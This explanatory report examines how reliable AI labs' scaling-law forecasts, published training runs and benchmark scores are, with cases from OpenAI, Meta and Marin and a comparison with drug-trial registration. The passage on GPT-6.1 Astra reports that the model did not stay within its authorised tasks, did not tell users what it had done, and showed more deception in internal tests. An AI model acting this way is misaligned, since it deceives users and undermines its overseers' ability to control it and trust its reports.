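The date of a prediction matters because a training run's final result becomes easier to predict as the run progresses. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that researchers can usually estimate the final loss about a third of the way through training. A forecast made halfway through is therefore much less impressive than one made before training starts, even if both are equally accurate.

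If a lab finalizes its forecast before training but publishes it afterwards, readers have only the lab's word that the forecast came first. They also can't tell how many other forecasts the lab made.

The forecaster also has to define in advance what counts as a miss, by naming the test, the version of the model and the margin of error. "This run will end at a loss of 1.90 on this text, give or take 0.01" is easier to score than "Performance will keep improving."

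The last thing to settle is how to measure the error. Percentages of the total loss are flattering, because much of a large model's loss may be floor that no run can remove. Take an invented lab that predicts a loss of 1.90 and gets 1.92, on a curve with a floor of 1.70:

- The miss is 0.02, or about 1% of the predicted loss.
- The lab expected to end 0.20 above the floor and ended 0.22 above it, so the miss is 10% of the predicted distance.
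- If the scaling exponent α is 0.10, a distance 1.1 times as large corresponds to 1.1^(1/0.10), or about 2.6 times, less compute.

The run only matched the loss that the curve predicted for a run about 2.6 times smaller. If it cost $500 million, the lab got the loss it had expected for roughly $190 million. A small miss in loss equals a large difference in spending because the curve is so shallow. Zhao and Ren show that halving the loss's distance from its floor takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is 1,024 times here.

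The compute equivalent of a percentage miss also depends on the floor. The same miss equals a factor of about 1.6 in compute with a floor of 1.50 and about 6.2 with a floor of 1.80. Readers therefore need the floor and exponent to judge a percentage that a lab reports.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described two forecasts, including one of GPT-4's final loss on text from the company's own codebase, which it had kept out of training. OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor on the loss to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and that the prediction was highly accurate.

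OpenAI published a graph on which GPT-4's point sits close to the extrapolated line, with compute scaled so that GPT-4's equals 1. It did not publish the real amount of compute, or give the predicted loss, the actual loss or the fitted parameters as numbers. Readers can see that the miss was small on the graph, but they can't reliably work out what factor of compute it corresponds to.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, using this relationship:

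−(average of log(pass rate)) = a·C^(−k)

C is compute, and a and k are fitted constants. The logarithm makes progress visible even when successes are rare. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to once in 1,000, an ordinary score stays near zero, but the logarithm shows the tenfold improvement.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because very low pass rates take an enormous number of attempts to measure. It sorted the other 149 into six buckets by difficulty and plotted only the third easiest, where the forecast was very close. It reported that the forecasts for the other buckets were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

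Admitting that miss counts in OpenAI's favour. Leaving out 15 problems is a bigger limitation, because the method only works on problems that small models already solve sometimes. People who worry about dangerous capabilities mostly want to know about tasks that small models can't do at all.

OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training began. It doesn't name anyone outside the company who held the forecasts, and it published them in March 2023, along with the results. OpenAI also said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs. Its 2026 loss chart came with no earlier forecasts for comparison.

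In February 2023, before GPT-4 was released, an outsider published forecasts about it. The forecaster later scored them in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, but could not check several because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the model.

### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method Meta used to forecast benchmark scores for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained pilot models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP for each. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest pilot runs.

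In the first step, Meta fitted a straight line between training compute and the log-probability that the pilot models assigned to a benchmark's correct answers. In the second, it fitted an S-shaped curve between that log-probability and the share of questions the models got right. Meta also included its older Llama 2 models in this step, the largest of which had used about 1/50 of the flagship's compute. The second step therefore extrapolated much less far than the first, but it assumed that models trained on different data and with a different tokenizer would follow the same curve.

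Meta calls its forecast "quite accurate" and says the forecast slightly underestimated the flagship model's performance. It shows the result for one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and gives no figure for the error. The method allows a forecast before training begins, but Meta doesn't say when it finalized this one. The paper came out in July 2024 with the finished model.

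ARC Challenge was also a lenient test of Meta's forecast. After post-training, the flagship scored 96.9% on it and the 70-billion-parameter version 94.8%. Near the top of an S-curve, a large error in the predicted probability barely changes the predicted score. On a four-option test, the curve runs from 25% to 100% and is about a quarter as steep at 95% as at its midpoint. GPQA, a harder set of science questions on which the flagship scored 51.1%, would have been a more demanding test, but Meta shows no forecast for it.

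Meta also used its scaling experiments to choose the size of its flagship model. Its extrapolation suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and it trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. An outsider can't reproduce the recommended token count from the printed coefficients, which give about 10.5 trillion. An exponent of 0.538 instead of the printed 0.53 would account for the difference. Meta may have dropped the third digit, since rounding would have given 0.54.

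Meta also found that at large compute budgets, the loss hardly changes when a developer picks a somewhat larger or smaller model. The flagship's strong performance therefore doesn't confirm that 402 billion parameters was the best size.

### Why loss is easier to predict than capability

Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, each of which can get slightly better. Benchmarks usually mark a whole answer right or wrong, so a score can stay near zero and then rise sharply even when the model improves gradually. Suppose a task takes ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

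*About Delphi* documents a series of models from Marin, an open AI lab. Below about 10^21 FLOP, the models' benchmark scores stay close to chance even while the probabilities behind their answers improve smoothly. Marin, like Meta, therefore forecasts the probabilities first and then converts them into scores.

The conversion adds its own errors. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces much of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model puts on the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 will choose it if the other three get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but not if one of them gets 0.40. A forecaster who knows only the 0.30 can't tell whether the model will answer correctly.

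Averaging the loss also discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that forecasts benchmark scores from a model's losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.04%, 38% lower than that of the usual S-curves fitted to average loss. It still ranked competing training set-ups wrongly about a quarter of the time. Outsiders can't apply the method to OpenAI's or Anthropic's charts because both labs published only averages.

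Forecasts based on pretraining also leave out whatever reinforcement learning adds later, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed.

### How often benchmark scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study that had trained models on several bodies of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They checked whether each task's score followed a simple formula:

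score = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Scores improved smoothly enough for the formula to fit on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as the models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

They also found that the choice of held-out text can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one set of training data looked better when they measured loss on web text, and a rival set looked better when they measured it on computer code. OpenAI's 2026 chart measures loss only on code, so it may be a good guide to models' progress in programming but a worse one for other skills.

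Trends also differed between the first study and a second one on three of the ten tasks they shared. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, and the two studies used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

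The BoolQ result is a reason not to treat 39% as a fixed success rate. Some tasks probably look unpredictable because the models tested were too small or too similar, and the largest in the second study had only a billion parameters. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their result describes current practice and that better methods might improve it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives some support to the view that downstream performance can be predicted, with close fits on popular tests such as HellaSwag, PIQA and SciQ.

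In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. Their own check supported this, with two different architectures showing the same relationship between loss and score on an easy science test. The relationship no longer holds when a developer changes the data.

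A lab comparing designs on one dataset can rely on loss with some confidence. Forecasts that span several generations of a lab's models are less reliable, because labs rework their training data between generations. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, and changed how it filtered the data.

### Forecasts by open projects

Marin publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works, so outsiders can see a forecast before the result exists. For Delphi, it fitted a scaling law to small models and preregistered a prediction of the final loss for a run of 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the compute used for the fit. The loss of the finished 25-billion-parameter model was within 0.2% of the prediction. On the invented curve above, a 0.2% error would equal a factor of about 1.2 in compute, compared with 2.6 for the 1% miss.

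Marin released the models, repeats of the largest runs with different random seeds, and the data behind every figure, with a link to each run's log. The 0.2% figure covers only loss. Marin also used the two-step method to forecast scores on programming, mathematics and general-knowledge tests, but gives no comparable headline figure for those.

A second forecast followed in spring 2026. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion parameters). A summary accompanying Liang's post reports that the run beat the forecast. A loss below the forecast is still a forecasting error, and a reader would have to compare the final loss with 2.252 to measure it.

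Physicists have tried the same approach on models of particle collisions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to the best runs from 136 combinations of model size and compute, then tested it by training five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. However, readers saw the forecasts and results at the same time.

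A cheaper test is to set aside the large models in an existing dataset and predict their results from the small ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) does this with Epoch's reconstruction of the Chinchilla runs, using models of up to 4 billion parameters to predict larger ones. The average error was 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a more flexible formula. Errors were larger for loss on LAMBADA, a narrower test of guessing the last word of a passage, averaging 5.9% on one set of models and 10.2% on another. A formula that left out the loss floor was off by about 22% on both sets. Backtests like these are weaker evidence than real forecasts because researchers can see the results while they choose the formula.

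The table compares the forecasts made for new models whose distance from the pilot runs is public.

| Forecast | Target's compute relative to the largest pilot | When outsiders saw the forecast | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | At least 10,000 times | After the run | Highly accurate, no figure |
| GPT-4, part of HumanEval | At least 1,000 times | After the run | Close, except on the easiest problems |
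| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | 3,800 times | After the run | Slight underestimate, no figure |
| Delphi, loss | About 300 times | Before the result | Within 0.2% |
| Particle physics, five losses | Up to 113 times | After the runs | Within 0.66% |

The best-documented forecasts also extrapolated the least. GPT-4's loss forecast extrapolated more than 30 times further than Delphi's, and errors grow with distance. Delphi's largest run was also small by the major labs' standards, using about 1/380 of the compute of Llama 3's flagship model. Marin's success with Delphi makes OpenAI's claim more believable because it publicly shows that the method can work, but it doesn't establish how large OpenAI's error was.

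### Whether the labs' own stakes make their forecasts reliable

The best reason to trust the labs is that they spend their own money based on these forecasts. OpenAI couldn't afford to tune a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error, so it needed small runs to predict the large model's results reliably. Meta used its extrapolation to choose the size of a model that it trained on up to 16,000 high-end chips. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), says that precise predictions let research teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that they will pay off. A team that forecast carelessly would waste its employer's money, and its colleagues would find out within months.

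This is a strong argument that labs make their internal forecasts carefully, but those forecasts can still be wrong. The mistaken 2020 scaling law that influenced the size of GPT-3 went uncorrected for two years, despite the money at stake.

A forecast can also be accurate enough to guide spending but too rough to support a precise public claim. Llama 3's loss was so insensitive to model size that Meta could have misjudged the best size by tens of billions of parameters with little harm. Internal decisions often require only knowing which of two options is better, but readers of a published curve may take its exact values seriously.

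A lab's incentives change again when it decides what to publish. Bowman also calls this kind of prediction "a powerful tool for driving investment". A manager deciding whether to fund a run can ask how the company's last five forecasts turned out, but an outside investor sees only the one in the company's paper. OpenAI and Meta both knew their results before they published, so either could have withheld a bad miss, and the money they had staked on the forecast would have given them no reason to disclose it.

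In the labs' favour, OpenAI reported a result that fell short of its forecast, and neither lab claimed that everything was predictable. Meta's admission that its forecast was too low was less damaging, since its model did better than expected. The evidence suggests that the labs believed these forecasts and that the forecasts were roughly right, but it doesn't establish that they were typical of the forecasts the labs made.

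The incentive argument would also apply to published forecasts if labs published them before the result, because a miss would then embarrass them. Marin took that risk when it published its forecast of 2.252. Commercial labs have more to lose, because rivals would learn from a detailed forecast how large the planned model was and roughly when to expect it. But a lab could publish only the predicted loss, the test and the margin of error, without the model's size. OpenAI already publishes losses for models it hasn't released, so publishing the loss it expects from its next run would reveal little more than it does now, though it would do so earlier.

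## Finding the training runs that were not published

Selective publication means reporting the runs, measures or predictions that turned out well and leaving out the others. It can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. For example, a lab that publishes one accurate forecast may have made ten and left out the other nine. Refitting the curve or scoring the published forecast won't reveal them, because both checks use only what the lab chose to release.

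### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a lab makes ten independent forecasts, each with a 30% chance of falling within the stated tolerance. The chance that all ten miss is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If the lab publishes only one successful forecast, it looks skilled, although on average seven of its ten forecasts miss.

Now compare it with a better lab, whose forecasts land 90% of the time, and ask how well a reader could tell the two apart:

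- If a lab commits to one forecast in advance and it lands, that result is three times as likely to come from the better lab.
- If a lab makes ten forecasts and publishes only a successful one, the reader learns almost nothing. The better lab practically always has a success to publish, and the worse lab has one 97% of the time.
- If a lab publishes all ten and nine land, that result is about 2,800 times as likely to come from the better lab.

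This assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Ten forecasts from one fitted curve tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the worse lab would have a success to publish only 30% of the time. Real forecasts probably fall between these two extremes.

Selection can also distort a curve made of real measurements. For the invented lab in the previous section, the loss floor was 1.70, the expected loss was 1.90 and the exponent was 0.10. If repeated runs of the same model vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest loss out of ten runs will be about 0.015 below the average. On this curve, getting the same reduction by scaling would take about 2.2 times the compute. If the lab reports the best of ten runs at every model size, all the points move down by a similar amount and the slope hardly changes. If it does so only for its largest model, the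 curve bends downwards at the end and chance variation looks like an acceleration.

No lab would pay to repeat its largest training run ten times just to publish the result closest to its prediction. But it could get a similar effect cheaply by choosing among several saved versions of the model or several sets of test text.

### Omissions and the traces they leave

Results can drop out of the public record in several ways, and some are much easier to notice from outside than others.

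| Omission | Effect on the published curve | Possible trace outside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| A run that diverged, or that the lab restarted | Training looks smoother and cheaper than it was | Delays, or staff accounts of the run |
| An abandoned model | A point that might have shown a stall is missing | An earlier announcement, a skipped version number, a leak |
| A recipe changed midway | A gain from the new recipe looks like a gain from scale | A jump in the loss during training, if the lab publishes it |
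| A measure swapped after the results came in | Progress looks faster or steadier than on the original measure | Older reports that use a different test |
| A prediction that missed | The lab's forecasting looks more accurate | None, unless someone outside already had the prediction |

OpenAI's record on the choice of measure is fairly reassuring. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 and its 2026 chart both use loss on the company's own codebase, so OpenAI evidently didn't invent this kind of test in 2026 to get a steeper curve. Outsiders can't tell, however, whether the two tests use the same files.

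### What a complete record looks like

In 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with an unusually frank engineers' logbook. The logbook covers about two months of crashes, restarts and changed settings. Meta's researchers counted at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier saved copy of the model.

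Marin, the open project behind the Delphi forecasts, wrote a similar account of its 32-billion-parameter model. Training went roughly as expected for about 70,000 steps, apart from frequent spikes in the loss. The team tried limiting how much each step could change the parameters, and accidentally switched off one of its safeguards for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000, the team could no longer control the spikes. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state helped only briefly, and the loss eventually rose under a replacement optimizer. The team then added a stabilising calculation to the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and continued from the existing parameters. The spikes stopped, and the loss recovered from the switch within about 10 billion tokens.

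The last stage of training also failed the first time. The training data accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Leaked questions usually raise a score, but these were in a different format from the one Marin used for testing, and the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The team also found a fault in how it shuffled the data. It returned to step 160,000, fixed both problems and repeated the stage, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

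Marin correctly reports that the finished model trained on 6.437 trillion tokens, but this total excludes the short rescue attempts and the abandoned last stage. That stage alone used 1.074 trillion tokens, so about a seventh of the tokens Marin processed contributed nothing to the released model. A reader who used the published total to budget for a similar model would set the budget too low.

Commercial developers occasionally disclose failures too. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes a start-up that trained a 400-billion-parameter model for about $20 million. In early runs, the model stopped using some of its specialised sub-networks and no longer improved. The team was short of time, so it introduced a new balancing method and five other fixes at once, and the full run then had no loss spikes. Someone who saw only the loss curve from that run would assume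 the design had worked the first time.

### Which omissions change the conclusion

Most unpublished runs don't matter. Researchers start small runs to find bugs or try out a setting, and nobody needs a report on each one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reasonably limited its release to logs of about 2,000 runs, noting that it left out many much smaller ones used to build intuition.

Keeping only the best runs can also be legitimate. *Predict before you train* tried several learning rates and random seeds for each combination of model size and compute, and kept the run with the lowest loss. Its goal was a scaling law for well-tuned models, so badly tuned runs would have been of little use. The paper also stated this rule and applied it at every size.

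An omission is more serious when the missing run was close in size to the model in the forecast, or when the lab decided to drop it after seeing the result. Testing an omission's effect means putting the run back and checking whether the forecast or the slope changes, which outsiders can rarely do. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* excluded Chinchilla runs with a loss above 3.15 from its analysis, assuming they had trained too briefly. The recovered data didn't include each run's learning-rate schedule, so the paper had to use a cutoff, which is sensible but still a guess about another team's experiments.

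For a forecast of a frontier model, the most worrying omissions are other very large runs. A lab can afford only a few of these, so leaving out one or two could change the forecast considerably.

### GPT-4.5

In late 2024, news outlets began reporting that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a disappointment. Digital Trends summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site, in which anonymous OpenAI employees said the improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that the new model was not reliably better at coding.

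The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had done at least two large Orion training runs, each lasting months. Both fell short of researchers' hopes, according to PYMNTS's summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. The Journal article, Seetharaman's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), also gave an estimate of about half a billion dollars per run.

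The Journal had described Orion as the future GPT-5, but OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in the accompanying paper that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", then deleted the line hours later for unclear reasons. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

OpenAI did publish GPT-4.5, its disappointing model, and later included its loss in the 2026 figures. That loss is clearly lower than GPT-4o's, so GPT-4.5 looks like a success on the chart. People complained about what the model could do, especially for its price.

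It's also unclear whether GPT-4.5 missed a scaling prediction. "Less than researchers had hoped for" could mean that the loss was higher than forecast, or that the loss matched the forecast but the capabilities were underwhelming. OpenAI published no GPT-4.5 forecast that would settle this. If the Journal's sources were right that there were at least two large runs, one of them may not have its own point on the chart.

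GPT-4.5 also differed from GPT-4 in more than scale. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, saying that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4. The team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the run across several computing clusters.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that OpenAI had every reason to release GPT-5, so its absence suggested that scaling had stopped working. He compared the missing model to the dog that didn't bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. He had a point about OpenAI's old approach, since GPT-4.5 was the last model the company planned to build that way. But capabilities kept improving through reinforcement learning, and by OpenAI's figures its pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. A missing model is a reason to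 ask what happened, but outsiders can't tell from its absence whether a training run failed or the lab changed its plans.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, while it was still training. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta had also used Behemoth to train two smaller models it released, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*.

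In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* notes that the Journal cited unnamed sources, who blamed training problems. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that Meta was reportedly worried Behemoth wouldn't live up to the company's earlier claims, and that Meta's shares fell more than 3% that day. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had never publicly committed to a release date and didn't comment.

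These four outlets were all repeating one newspaper's report, so they count as one source. A New York Times report in July supported it. According to the summary in *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* (2025), Meta had by then finished training Behemoth, had held it back because of "poor internal performance", and was considering abandoning it. Meta never released the model, so outsiders couldn't test the scores it had claimed in April.

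Behemoth is the clearest public case of a very large training run whose final result was not published. Outsiders know about it mainly because Meta announced the model early. If Meta had waited for the final results, its published models would have run from Llama 3 to the smaller Llama 4 models with no visible gap. The fall in Meta's share price also illustrates why a company might prefer to announce less.

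Leaks are selective too. Staff have little reason to tell a reporter about a run that went to plan, so press coverage probably makes failures look more common than they are.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Unlike in the other two cases, a named company official explained why. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model didn't quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model.

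NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model had improved in some ways, including being less likely to give up on hard tasks. The cancellation therefore isn't evidence of failed scaling, and leaving such a model off a chart could even make progress look slower than it was. Readers need to know why a lab held a model back to tell which way the gap in its releases distorts the curve.

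### What a complete register revealed in medicine

Drug companies could also choose which results to publish. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, requires them to register every trial they intend to use in seeking approval. The FDA's files therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared those files with the published literature on 12 antidepressants. Their comparison covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The table gives their results, as cited in *Reporting bias in medical research*.

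| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

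One statistical method for detecting this kind of bias from published results alone is the funnel plot, which compares each trial's effect with its size. If companies have suppressed small, unsuccessful trials, the plot should look lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the plots of published data did not look lopsided for any of the 12 drugs. The bias became visible only with the regulator's complete list of trials. A scaling curve could likewise fit the published runs perfectly even if important runs are missing.

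The same analysis found that a list of trials isn't enough. Every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had been published, yet the drug's effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, because some articles had reported analyses selectively. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* examined a larger group of 105 trials and found ten negative ones that journals had reported as positive, because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched which outcome counted as the main one. An AI lab would therefore have to fix the test and the margin of error in advance, as well as list its runs.

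The comparison with medicine explains the incentive well. In both fields, the organisation that pays for an experiment sees the result first, benefits from good news and largely decides what outsiders see. But the sizes of the effects don't carry over, so the 32% overstatement in medicine doesn't imply that published scaling curves are also 32% too optimistic.

Omitting a training run can also be more innocent than omitting a drug trial. Antidepressant trials all estimate roughly the same quantity, how much a drug helps, so dropping the trials with poor results biases the average. Many failed training runs only reveal a software bug. A lab is also entitled to draw a curve from its best recipes if it says so. And anyone can test a released model, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients.

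The FDA can insist on a complete list of a drug's trials because companies need its approval to sell the drug. AI labs don't need anyone's approval to publish a scaling prediction, so no one can require a complete list of their training runs as a condition of approval.

### Registering runs and predictions

A run registry would list all of a lab's training runs, and the lab would enter each one before knowing its result. To keep the list manageable, it could cover only runs above some size, such as 1% of the compute of the lab's largest model, plus any smaller runs that the lab uses in a published fit. Each entry would give the run's purpose, its planned compute, the test to be used, and the predicted loss with a margin of error. When the run ended, the lab would add the result, even if it had abandoned the model or restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

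Marin already works much like this. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to its discussion, logs and conclusion. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes how the team put the architecture, data and predicted loss for its largest model, with 535 billion parameters, on GitHub. The note also reports that Marin's earlier 129-billion-parameter run finished within 1% of its forecast.

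Marin's parent organisation also publicly predicted the large model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The organisation announced the prediction on 2 September, about two weeks into an eleven-week run. That is early enough to make the forecast meaningful, although a prediction published before training began would be better.

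The run finished on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) plots the run's training loss at every logged step and marks five changes made during training: one to how the chips share the work, two to the training data, and two to the length of text the model reads at once. Without those marks, a reader could easily mistake a drop in loss caused by more predictable data for an improvement in the model.

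Mid-run changes are awkward for a registry because the finished run may not match the one in the forecast. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models retain during pretraining, handles such problems well. The researchers recorded every prediction before the relevant data existed or before they had read it, and added later changes as dated amendments. Their published list marks each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and they never count an unscoreable one as a pass. The list includes the one prediction for their early pilot, which failed. They also set aside three replication runs, trained but not yet examined, to test further predictions.

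Dates in a lab's own files aren't sufficient proof, because anyone who controls the files can backdate them. Someone else would need to hold a copy of the registry. Checking that the lab had entered all its runs would also require access to its computing records.

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in 2023 for a national registry of large AI models, though a list of models would miss many abandoned runs. Li and colleagues drew up a checklist for research papers that covers the number of models trained, their sizes and their training data. OpenAI's 2023 plan to register capability predictions suggests that the idea of registration isn't new to the labs.

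### The labs' reasons for silence

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training compute and data. The competitive concern is legitimate, because a list of failed runs would help rivals avoid the same expensive mistakes.

A registry doesn't have to be public. A lab could give its entries to an independent body that publishes only the number of runs, the predictions and the results after a delay. The lab could also seal a prediction on its own by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. If the lab adds some random text to the document first, outsiders can't work out what it says from the code, but they can later confirm that the lab hasn't changed the document.

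A lab could seal ten different forecasts for one run and open only the one that proved accurate, which would bring back the 97% problem. To prevent this, each run would get one numbered entry, and the lab would have to open every entry by a fixed date, including those for runs it abandoned.

Another objection is that thieves could use a live list of large runs to learn when a valuable model exists and which computing site to attack. Leaving out locations and delaying publication would remove most of that risk, but whoever held the confidential entries would also become a target.

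Cost is the weakest of the three objections because labs already need detailed logs to run their experiments. Marin's system records the settings, code versions, datasets and results of every step, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The project had only ten full-time staff by September 2026. A commercial lab's added work would mostly be agreeing on definitions and reviewing what to release, for perhaps a few dozen runs a year.

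But OpenAI or Anthropic would give up more than Marin does by publishing full logs, so Marin's example doesn't show that openness would do little harm to a market leader. Marin is a non-profit project with no share price to protect, and donated computing power supported its largest run. It also has fewer secrets worth stealing. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Marin's Snowball model nine to fifteen months behind the best models of similar size whose parameters are free to download.

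## Re-measuring the capability scores that labs report

Outsiders can't see a lab's unpublished training runs, but they can pay for access to a released model and test it. Benchmark scores are therefore the easiest of a lab's figures to check, and capability forecasts and calendar trends depend on them. When outsiders have repeated simple tests, their results have mostly matched the labs' figures. On harder tests, the set-up can affect the score as much as the model does. Outsiders can't test some of the labs' most striking claims, which concern work inside the company.

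### How a lab produces a score

A score describes a model under particular test conditions. When a lab tests its own model, it chooses nearly all of them:

- The test and its version. Benchmark makers correct faulty questions and add harder ones, so two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.
- The model. A lab can test any saved version, with or without the safeguards that customers get.
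- The harness, which is the software around the model during a test. It sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts.
- The prompts and the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works on a problem before answering.
- The grading. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended ones often need a human or another AI model as judge.
- The scores that appear in the announcement.

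The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has an 83% chance of getting it right at least once in five independent tries.

Readers rarely see a lab make these choices, but some became visible when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores changed within hours. Some had changed back by the next day.

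| Test | Model | First copy | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, a hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

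OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved version of the model, the test harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. The 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose models scored higher on a medical test, and OpenAI soon reversed several of the changes that had made Astra look better. The changes seem more likely to have been the result of haste than of a plan. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are normal before a launch, but he wants companies to explain what they changed.

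Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a lab can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing. They also found that OpenAI's technical document for Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

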